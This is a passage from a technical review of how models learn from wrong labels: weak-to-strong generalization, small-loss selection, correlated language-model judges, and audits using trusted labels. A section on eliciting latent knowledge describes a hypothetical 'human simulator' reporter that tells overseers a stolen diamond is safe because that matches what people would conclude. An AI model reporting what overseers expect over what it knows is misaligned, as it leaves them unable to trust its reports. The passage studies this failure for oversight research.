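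The method also depends on the student learning correct labels before wrong ones. The weight α starts at zero and reaches its maximum, 0.75 for the largest students, after a fifth of training. For these students it passes 0.5 after about 13 per cent, and from then on the target always favours the student's current answer. The confidence loss then protects a correct answer from a wrong label, but if the student has already picked up the supervisor's error, the loss reinforces it, as early-learning regularization would.

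Several methods designed for random label errors did not help. Burns and colleagues found that Zhang and Sabuncu's loss function did no better than cross-entropy. It gives more weight to examples the student already fits, so it offers little protection against errors that are easy to learn. Dropout and larger penalties on the weights did not significantly improve results either. When the researchers added random flips to the supervisor's labels, students imitated the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

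They also tried a form of sample selection that kept only the 5 to 20 per cent of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60 per cent of the supervisor's labels were correct and stopped helping once around 70 to 80 per cent were. These were all preliminary tests without careful tuning, so they do not rule the methods out.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

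An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* isolates the effect of the kind of error by keeping the share of wrong labels fixed.

One experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions, and linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as a list of numbers. The supervisor received only the first part of the list, while the student received all of it and so could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The student was little more accurate than the supervisor, and agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

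They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. The student had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. However, these classifiers were trained to the end, so the result shows only what a student finally learns.

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues tracked the student during training. They took datasets with true labels and flipped as many as a real weak model would get wrong. In different versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between versions, although the supervisor's accuracy was always the same.

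The timing also varied with the type of error. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved at first and then began to learn its errors, while those trained on randomly flipped labels often improved throughout training. Students learned errors much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts than when the errors came from a real weak model.

The length rule here is more complicated than the examiner's, because a student has to work out the true answer and then reverse it if the prompt is long. The linear classifier in the examiner example could not learn that rule at all, because length would not favour either label. For a pretrained language model, it was apparently enough that length showed where the labels were wrong. (If most of the long prompts in a dataset had the same true answer, length would also have predicted the label directly, which would have made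 the rule easier.)

In the last experiment, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's label, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" Average PGR was 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The uncertainty on the 0.046 was ±0.108, so the average gain could easily be zero, though the confidence loss did help on several tasks.

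Here the cue in the prompt is as simple, consistent and conspicuous as it can be. A student that copies its answers from the prompt fits wrong labels just as well as correct ones, so its losses are no guide to which labels are wrong. The confidence loss probably had so little effect because the student was already copying by the time its own answers began to outweigh the labels.

### Are larger students better at copying?

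Larger students have more capacity to imitate their supervisor, but they copied its errors less. The trend was strongest on the questions the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when Burns and colleagues measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Earlier studies had also found that a network has difficulty reproducing another network's predictions even when it has the capacity to.

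This is consistent with the finding that accuracy fell when the gap was large, because a large student can lose accuracy after a high peak and still share fewer errors with its supervisor than a small student does.

This evidence is reassuring, but it may not carry over to human supervisors. Language models become very good at predicting what people will say because they are pretrained on vast amounts of human writing, but that pretraining did not teach the students to imitate small models. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that future models may easily imitate human errors and that their own results may be too optimistic.

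This worry has an older form. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show, and researchers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training labels come from people who watch the video. The reporter could learn to do either of two things:

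- A direct translator answers from what the system has worked out about the vault. If a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, it answers that the diamond is gone.
- A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video, and so answers that the diamond is safe.

If people label every training example correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well. If people make any mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. Alignment Research Center's follow-up report, *ELK prize results*, also considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, so that a preference for simple solutions would favour the simulator too.

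Christiano and colleagues were looking for ways a training method could fail, and did not predict that it would. They thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. But their distinction implies that small-loss selection can work only if the student behaves like a direct translator for some part of its training. A direct translator has a high loss on exactly the examples that people mislabelled, so selection could remove them, whereas a human simulator has a low loss on all of those examples.

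Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings must therefore predict these errors too, so a system that learns the ratings perfectly has learned something other than what people want.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about the best possible predictor, but it leaves open how quickly a student with limited data approaches that predictor. The larger students that copied fewer errors had not reached that point, and neither had the models that failed to learn pupils' algebra misconceptions from final answers alone. But when labels were flipped on the longest prompts, the errors were easy to describe in a few words, and students learned them quickly.

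The reward-modelling results can't settle the question, because the "true" labels in that task were people's own preferences. If people preferred an answer only because it was long, a student that did the same would count as correct. The experiment measured whether the student copied the small model's errors, but it couldn't show whether the student copied errors in people's preferences.

### A proof that early stopping can work

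*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student can at some point in training fit all of its supervisor's correct labels and none of the wrong ones. In the paper's setup, each input has three patches. Two contain signals that indicate the class, and the third contains random noise. Each signal is easy or hard, so an input can have two easy signals, two hard ones, or one of each.

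The supervisor is a linear network, so it cannot use the hard signals. Each hard signal can appear in a positive or a negative form, and both indicate the same class, but a linear network that gives one form a positive score must give the other a negative score. The supervisor therefore labels items correctly when they have at least one easy signal, and does no better than chance when they have only hard ones.

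The student has a hidden layer and can learn both the easy and the hard signal. It learns them from the items that contain both, which the supervisor labels correctly because of the easy signal. The student can then apply the hard signal to the items on which the supervisor guessed. If training stops at the right time, the student predicts the true class of every training example and makes almost no errors on new ones.

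The proof requires enough data for the student to learn signals faster than it memorizes noise, and far more items with both kinds of signal than with only hard ones. The result also depends on how often the supervisor guesses correctly on the hard-only items. In one of the experiments, 40 per cent of the items had only easy signals, 30 per cent had only hard ones and 30 per cent had both. For every 100 items, hard signals appear 30 times in the mixed items, always with the correct label, and 60 times in the hard-only items, with the correct label about half the time. About 60 of the 90 appearances therefore have the correct label, and the errors partly cancel out, as random label flips would. If the supervisor got every hard-only item wrong, 60 of the 90 would have the wrong label, and the student would learn to associate the hard signals with the wrong labels.

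With 20,000 examples, the student in this experiment reached almost perfect test accuracy while its predictions still disagreed with the supervisor's wrong labels. With further training, its accuracy fell. Oh and colleagues did not prove that this must happen, but they suggest that once the student has learned the signals, the mislabelled hard-only items dominate the weight updates, as mislabelled examples do late in training under random noise, and the student begins to forget what it had learned.

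With less data, early stopping was not essential. A student with 2,000 examples fitted all its labels and still beat the supervisor, whose accuracy was 85.1 per cent. A student with 75 examples did about as well as the supervisor.

Their test on altered MNIST images, in which some digits were almost too dim to see, is less convincing. The student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. The theory predicts this rise and fall, but the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across only five runs at each size.

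In other theories too, training past some point does harm. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), early stopping keeps the student from imitating too many of the teacher's mistakes. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a student that learned a hard feature in pretraining and can forget it if it trains too long on the teacher's labels.

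Besides early stopping, a limited number of labels could explain why a student doesn't fully copy its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses linear students that don't reproduce their teacher even when trained to the end. A student that sees m labelled inputs can adjust its parameters in only m directions, which may be too few to copy the teacher exactly. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues' remark that unlimited data would lead to perfect imitation. Collecting more labels from the same supervisor could therefore eventually make the student worse.

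The errors a student inherits depend on what it can learn. According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a linear student copies the supervisor's error in the directions it has learned and strongly dampens it in the others. The supervisor's blind spots limit how well the student can do. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, likewise find that a student inherits the errors it can represent. They add that unlabelled data alone cannot show how much a given student will gain from its supervisor.

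### Supervisors that learned from biased data

A supervisor may have learned a shortcut. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies data with a majority group, such as cows in pastures, and a minority group, such as cows in deserts. The supervisor learns from true labels on a dataset with minority share η_ℓ, then labels a dataset with minority share η_u for the student.

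In their simplest case, the student has plenty of labels, and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. Up to a common factor, the expected errors on test data with a minority share of η_t are

$$\text{supervisor: } p+(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\,r,\qquad \text{student: } 1+(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\,r.$$

Here p is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the groups, while r measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. With p = 3, r = 50 and a balanced test set (η_t = 0.5), the supervisor's error is 11 and the student's is 1 if the minority makes up 10 per cent of both training sets. If the student's data are balanced instead, the student's error rises to 9.

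When the supervisor is biased, giving the student more balanced data can make the student worse, because the supervisor is least reliable on minority examples and a balanced dataset contains more of them. Liu, Dong and Lei saw the same pattern with pretrained image models on four datasets. When the supervisor had learned from biased data, students beat it if their own data had the same bias, but their advantage shrank as the data became more balanced.

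The student can also fail to beat its supervisor. With p and r as before, a supervisor trained on data with 40 per cent minority examples has an error of 3.5, while a student trained on data with only 10 per cent minority examples has an error of 5.5, however many labels it gets.

Their remedy resembles sample selection. After the first round of training, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain the student on these with Zhang and Sabuncu's loss function. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on typical and untypical backgrounds, the average relative improvement was 7 per cent overall and 21 per cent for the group on which the student did worst.

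When the supervisor was biased, selection mattered more than the loss function. On Waterbirds, keeping all the examples lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by one point. The confident examples included fewer from the minority group, which seems to be part of why the method worked. Xia and colleagues had found that discarding rare classes was harmful, but their rare images were mostly labelled correctly, whereas here the supervisor's labels were least reliable for the minority group.

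These results do not cover every kind of systematic error. In the theory, both models can represent the right answer, and the supervisor errs because it learned from too few, slightly noisy labels. A supervisor that follows a false rule would keep making the same errors however much data it had.

### Filtering the supervisor's answers

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, filter the labels before training the student on them. The supervisor answers each mathematics question ten times, writing out its reasoning. Its most frequent answer becomes the label, and the share of attempts that gave this answer is the confidence. In the first stage, the student trains only on questions where the confidence is above a threshold.

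A stricter threshold made the labels more accurate, but beyond a point it made the student worse. The filter removes questions that are hard for the supervisor. On MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, raising the threshold lowered the average level from 3.48 to 2.66 and the share of counting and probability problems from 10.8 to 4.3 per cent.

The second stage therefore brings back some hard questions. The student from the first stage, which is now better than the supervisor, answers each discarded question several times. The method adds the high-confidence answers to the first set and trains a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with PGR in brackets.

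| Student | All of the supervisor's labels | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 75.20% (0.07) | 80.28% (0.99) | 81.50% (1.21) |
| DeepSeek 67B | 62.39% (0.51) | 71.11% (0.83) | 72.94% (0.90) |

A PGR above 1 means the student did better than a copy trained on the dataset's own solutions. For Llama, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only about 5.6 points. With 1,319 test questions, chance typically moves a score by about one point, or 0.2 of PGR, so the second stage's gain of 1.2 points is uncertain. These results are also the best from several thresholds. For both students, the first stage's gain is much larger than chance would explain.

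This filter had a much larger effect than the similar one Burns and colleagues tried, possibly because the supervisor here works through each question ten times. Calculation errors can produce many different numbers, so a number the supervisor gets nine times out of ten is probably right.

But consistency is a sign of correctness only when the supervisor's errors vary. A supervisor that misapplies a rule can give the same wrong answer all ten times, and the filter then keeps the label. If the student learns that error in the first stage, it may repeat the error as consistently on the discarded questions, and the second stage would add more examples of it to the training set.

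## How can one tell whether small loss still marks a clean label, and what helps when it does not?

The training labels alone cannot show whether small loss still marks a clean label. The examiner who passes every long answer gets a tenth of the marks wrong, but a second school could have the same answers and marks where long answers deserve to pass and every mark is correct. A network that starts from the same weights and sees the same batches will have the same losses after every step in both schools, so small-loss selection will keep the same examples.

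A validation set marked by the same examiner doesn't help, and neither does a second network or a more sophisticated statistic of the training history, because they all use the same answers and marks. As with the borderline answers of Im and Grigas, telling the two schools apart requires either an assumption about how the examiner errs or some marks from someone who doesn't follow the examiner's rule.

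### What several supervisors can and cannot reveal

Labels often come from several sources, and one might hope that comparing them would expose the errors. Li and Cai worked out how far this can go. They write each supervisor's output as the truth plus an error, g = f + e, and measure risk by the mean squared error. The student can represent only some functions, so it learns part of the supervisor's error and loses the rest:

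$$\text{supervisor's risk}=\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2+\lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2,\qquad \text{student's risk}=A+\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2.$$

Here e_in is the part of the error the student can represent, e_out is the rest, and A is the risk the student would have after training on clean labels.

In their example, A is 2 and the supervisor's error has two parts, of size 4 and 1, so its risk is 5. If the student cannot represent the larger part, its risk is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent the larger part but not the smaller one, its risk is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than using the supervisor directly. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases. For example, a student that reads typed copies of exam answers would filter out a supervisor's preference for neat handwriting but inherit a preference for length.

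Even unlimited unlabelled data cannot show which case applies. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs, the same two supervisors and the same students, but different true answers. Training a student on the first supervisor's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Without clean labels, any rule for deciding whether to train the student is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. We can learn how the supervisors' errors differ by comparing their labels, but we cannot detect an error they all share this way.

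Clean labels close this gap, and a small number may be enough. The best mixture of m supervisors depends on at most m − 1 unknown numbers, however many parameters the student has. With n clean labels, the expected excess risk of the chosen mixture is at most v(m − 1)/n, where v bounds the mean square of a clean label. For three supervisors, 200 clean labels and classes coded as −1 and 1, the bound is 0.01.

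Deciding whether training helps at all can take more clean labels. In simulations, Li and Cai counted how many were needed to decide correctly for all m mixtures 90 per cent of the time. About 100 to 110 were enough when the m questions were really the same question, but when the questions were unrelated, the number rose from 175 labels for two mixtures to 749 labels for 256 mixtures.

The theory covers squared error and a single linear learner with fixed settings, such as a linear classifier on top of a frozen network. Even choosing a different stopping time for each set of labels would break its assumptions, and all the experiments used artificial data, so the numbers don't carry over to a fine-tuned language model. The basic obstacle remains for any student, because adding something to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged.

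### An audit of the selected examples

A modest number of trusted labels is enough to check whether small-loss selection is working on a particular dataset:

1. Run the selection as usual and record which examples it keeps and which it rejects.
2. Draw a random sample from each pile. Ask a trusted person to label both samples without seeing the original labels or knowing which pile an example came from.
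3. Calculate the error rate of the original labels in each pile. If the method keeps a share k of the data, the unfiltered rate is k times the kept rate plus 1 − k times the rejected rate.
4. Compare the kept rate with the unfiltered rate.
5. Repeat the comparison within groups that share a suspected cue, such as long answers and short ones.

Suppose the trusted person finds 22 wrong labels among 200 kept examples. That is 11 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of

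$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.11\times0.89}{200}}\approx 0.043,$$

or about 4 percentage points either way. If 10 per cent of the labels were wrong before filtering, there is no sign of a gain. Selection might have lowered the rate slightly, to 7 or 8 per cent, but a filter that worked well would have left only a few errors in the sample.

The rejected examples can be more informative. The table shows what to expect when 10 per cent of the labels are wrong and the filter drops 10 per cent of the data. The last row is the earlier example in which length was three times as strong a feature as quality.

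| What the filter does | Wrong labels among 200 kept | Wrong labels among 50 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Removes exactly the errors | 0 | 50 |
| Drops examples at random | 20 | 5 |
| Drops clean short answers and keeps every error | 22 | 0 |

The difference between 20 and 22 wrong labels in the kept sample is too small to be informative. But if the filter dropped examples at random, a sample of 50 rejected examples would contain no wrong labels only about once in 200 tries. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the filter is more likely to keep wrongly labelled examples than clean ones.

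Splitting the kept sample by length would reveal the cause. About 44 of the 200 answers would be long, and all 22 errors would be among them, so about half of the long answers would have wrong labels.

Rare cues need their own samples, because a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of missing a cue that appears in 1 per cent of the data. Li and Cai find the same weakness in their theory when random clean labels fail to cover rare kinds of input. Checking many cues also produces false alarms. About one in twenty harmless cues will look suspicious at the usual 5 per cent level, so any finding should be confirmed on a fresh sample. The list of groups will omit any cue that nobody suspects, though reading through the wrong labels may reveal it.

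When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to sort questions with 20 per cent pair-flip noise, small-loss selection kept 74 per cent of the clean examples, and 81.5 per cent of what it kept was clean. It therefore rejected about 27 of every 100 examples, and 21 of those had clean labels. The error rate was 18.5 per cent among the kept examples and 24 per cent among the rejected ones. An audit of 200 kept examples could not reliably distinguish their error rate from the 20 per cent in the unfiltered data.

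When selection works, a much smaller audit is enough. In tests by Gui and colleagues, co-teaching cut the share of wrong labels from 45 per cent to under 8 per cent on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. Checking twenty examples would probably have revealed a drop that large.

### Reweighting and correcting with trusted labels

Trusted labels can also guide the training itself, as they did for MentorNet's learned weights. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) describes a method that trains a second model on held-out data and gives each training example the score

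$$\text{score}=\ell_{\text{current}}-\ell_{\text{held-out}},$$

which is its loss under the network in training minus its loss under the held-out model. The network then trains on the examples with the highest scores. An unusual but correctly labelled seven might have losses of 2.3 and 0.4, for a score of 1.9. A seven with a random wrong label might have losses of 2.3 and 3.0, for a score of −0.7. A typical seven that the network already recognizes has a current loss near zero and cannot score highly. The held-out model can be smaller than the main network and fairly inaccurate.

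This separates hard clean examples from random errors, which small-loss selection cannot do by itself. For systematic errors, the result depends on who labelled the held-out data. If the same examiner marked it, the held-out model would predict a pass for every long answer. The examiner's errors would then look learnable, and the method would favour them until the network had fitted them. With trusted marks on the held-out answers, the same errors would have a high held-out loss and a low score.

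Instead of changing weights, one can try to repair the labels. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) combines two models. One predicts the true label y from the input x, and the other estimates how true labels turn into the given label ỹ. Bayes' rule shows why both matter:

$$P(y\mid x,\tilde y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x)\,P(\tilde y\mid x,y).$$

Suppose the first model gives a long answer a 30 per cent chance of deserving a pass. The examiner passes all long answers, so the mark adds no information about quality and the corrected label is "fail". The examiner is always right on short answers, so their corrected label is the examiner's mark.

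Both models need examples with known true labels, but *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) trains them on a subset that is only likely to be clean. It selects this subset by training a network on all the data and keeping the examples for which the network predicts the given label, on the assumption that networks learn clean patterns early. This is circular for the examiner's marks. The network predicts "pass" for a bad long answer, which matches the label, so the example enters the clean subset. The correction step then estimates a near-zero error rate for the examiner. A few hundred trusted labels would prevent this, provided they included enough long answers.

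### Labellers whose errors differ

Several imperfect labellers may be easier to find than one reliable one. *InstanT* (2023) states a theorem that three informative labels per item are necessary and sufficient to work out error rates that depend on the input. With two classes, a label is informative if good and bad answers have different chances of getting a pass. The examiner's mark on a long answer is not informative in this sense, and three such examiners would be no better than one. The proof relies on Kruskal's theorem, which also requires the labellers' errors to be independent given the true answer.

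Language models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi},$$

which gives 2.18 for this panel. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right almost always.

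Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The true answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 people, and the sentences were often ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also equivalent to about two judges in a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

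Using different models helps a little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

Even a lower correlation may not prevent many shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a share of

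$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36, both will accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.8 per cent. A more accurate second labeller can therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

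Some evidence favours variety among models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models chosen for diversity against equally capable groups. The diverse groups' majority votes were wrong less often on all ten benchmarks and right more often on nine. Most of the reported gains were small. For example, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the diverse groups' votes were wrong 9.0 times per 100 instead of 9.9.

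If a cue is suspected of biasing the labels, choosing labellers who can't see it may be more effective. For example, a second examiner who reads summaries of equal length can't reward length directly. The answers on which the two examiners disagree are then good candidates for trusted labels.

### What a pretrained model already knows

A pretrained model learns its features before it is trained on the mislabelled data, so those features might help identify the wrong labels. Training on that data can quickly erase this advantage. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 per cent symmetric noise, Fan and Li compared the features of each mislabelled image with the typical features of its true class and of its given label. The share of these images that lay closer to the given label rose from 29.0 per cent in the first block of layers to 99.7 per cent in the last. This suggests judging labels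 with features from before the network trained on them, or at least from its early layers.

Yuan and colleagues use GPT-4o's judgement to help train a detector of wrong labels. They add two sets of trainable weights to a language model, one meant to fit clean examples and the other mislabelled ones, and keep an example if its loss is lower under the clean set. For training, they treat examples whose label GPT-4o agrees with as clean and examples with randomly changed labels as mislabelled. Label precision was above 99 per cent at noise rates of 20 and 40 per cent, where small-loss selection did about as well as chance. Asking GPT-4o directly whether each label was right gave a precision of about 70 per cent at 40 per cent noise.

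The figures are impressive, but the task suited the method. The noise was artificial, the detector was trained on random label changes, and GPT-4o can sort short questions into types quite well. A model that was itself biased towards long answers would classify the examiner's errors as clean labels.

Some methods use no outside labels and look for whatever true-or-false distinction is clearest to the model, but something other than truth may be clearer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding irrelevant features to solutions of school mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change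 of tense by less than 2.

They also tried to label political statements for factual accuracy. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. Combining many predictors, or adding supervision from easier tasks, helped only in some cases.

There may also be nothing to lead the model to the wanted concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels the model can predict from one another. When the hidden rule was to prefer poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. The same paper also reports a task that supports relying on the model. Five people's labels were perfectly consistent but only 60 per cent correct, while pretrained models did far better. So this remedy, like the confidence loss, works when the model already has the right concept and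 that concept is more salient to it than the labeller's cue.

### Weighting up the examples learned late

If a network learns the labeller's rule first, it may make sense to emphasize what it learns late, as in *Learning from Failure*. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) describes a simple method of this kind, Just Train Twice, which trains a network for a limited number of steps and then repeats each example it misclassifies several times in the training set. A new network then trains on the enlarged set. Small-loss selection would instead discard the misclassified examples.

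The examiner who applies the length rule only half the time marks 100 answers, 20 of them long. Fifteen of the long answers get a pass, including five that deserve to fail, and the other five get a correct fail. In the earlier example with a strong length cue, a model misclassified these five correct fails after one step, and a small-loss filter removed them. Just Train Twice would instead duplicate them in the training data. With three copies of each, the long answers would have 15 passes and 15 fails, so length would no longer predict the mark. The five wrong passes would then contradict the remaining pattern and have a high loss, so small-loss selection could find them.

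If the examiner never breaks the rule, there are no honest fails to repeat, and the method has nothing to work with.

Repeating the examples whose labels differ from a briefly trained network's predictions does harm when label errors are random, as Ahn and Yun found with similar methods. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels in a two-class task are wrong, and that the network predicts the true class 95 per cent of the time, whatever the label. Its predictions then differ from the labels of 95 mislabelled examples and 45 clean ones. If each of these appears five times in the new training set, the noise rate rises from 10 to 31 per cent.

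*Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021), an early workshop paper, found this problem in practice. With only 10 per cent uniform label noise, the highest-loss examples in three image datasets were overwhelmingly mislabelled, and training on them did much worse than training on random examples.

Whether to drop or repeat high-loss examples therefore depends on the kind of error, which the rejected examples in the audit can show. If most of their labels are wrong, selection is working as intended. If the labels are mostly clean and the examples share a feature, such as being long answers marked as fails, repeating them is more promising. Tuning the length of the first training run and the number of copies again requires trusted labels.

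### When nobody can supply trusted labels

For some tasks, no one can reliably say which labels are wrong, but people may still be able to label easier examples of a similar kind and hope that what the model learns from them carries over. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87 per cent of the time with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 67 per cent of the time with a model of 8 billion. Without labels for the hard task, a user would not know which of these results to expect.

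Contradictions can expose some errors without any trusted labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* pairs each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models both label both claims true, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The same check would catch the examiner who passes long answers, if someone wrote two equally long answers defending opposite conclusions. It cannot catch a labeller who accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. The check caught between 5 and 78 per cent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset and on how the researchers read the models' judgements, so finding no contradictions is only weak evidence that there are no shared errors.

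A model's confidence is not a reliable guide either. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed true answer. Every method they tested that used no labels for the task was about as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics.

The remaining option is to test the whole procedure on a similar task with known answers, after planting the kinds of systematic errors one is worried about. Canavan and colleagues recommend such stress tests because a method may fail without warning where no one can check it. Failure is a good reason not to rely on small loss, but the test covers only the cues that someone thought to plant.
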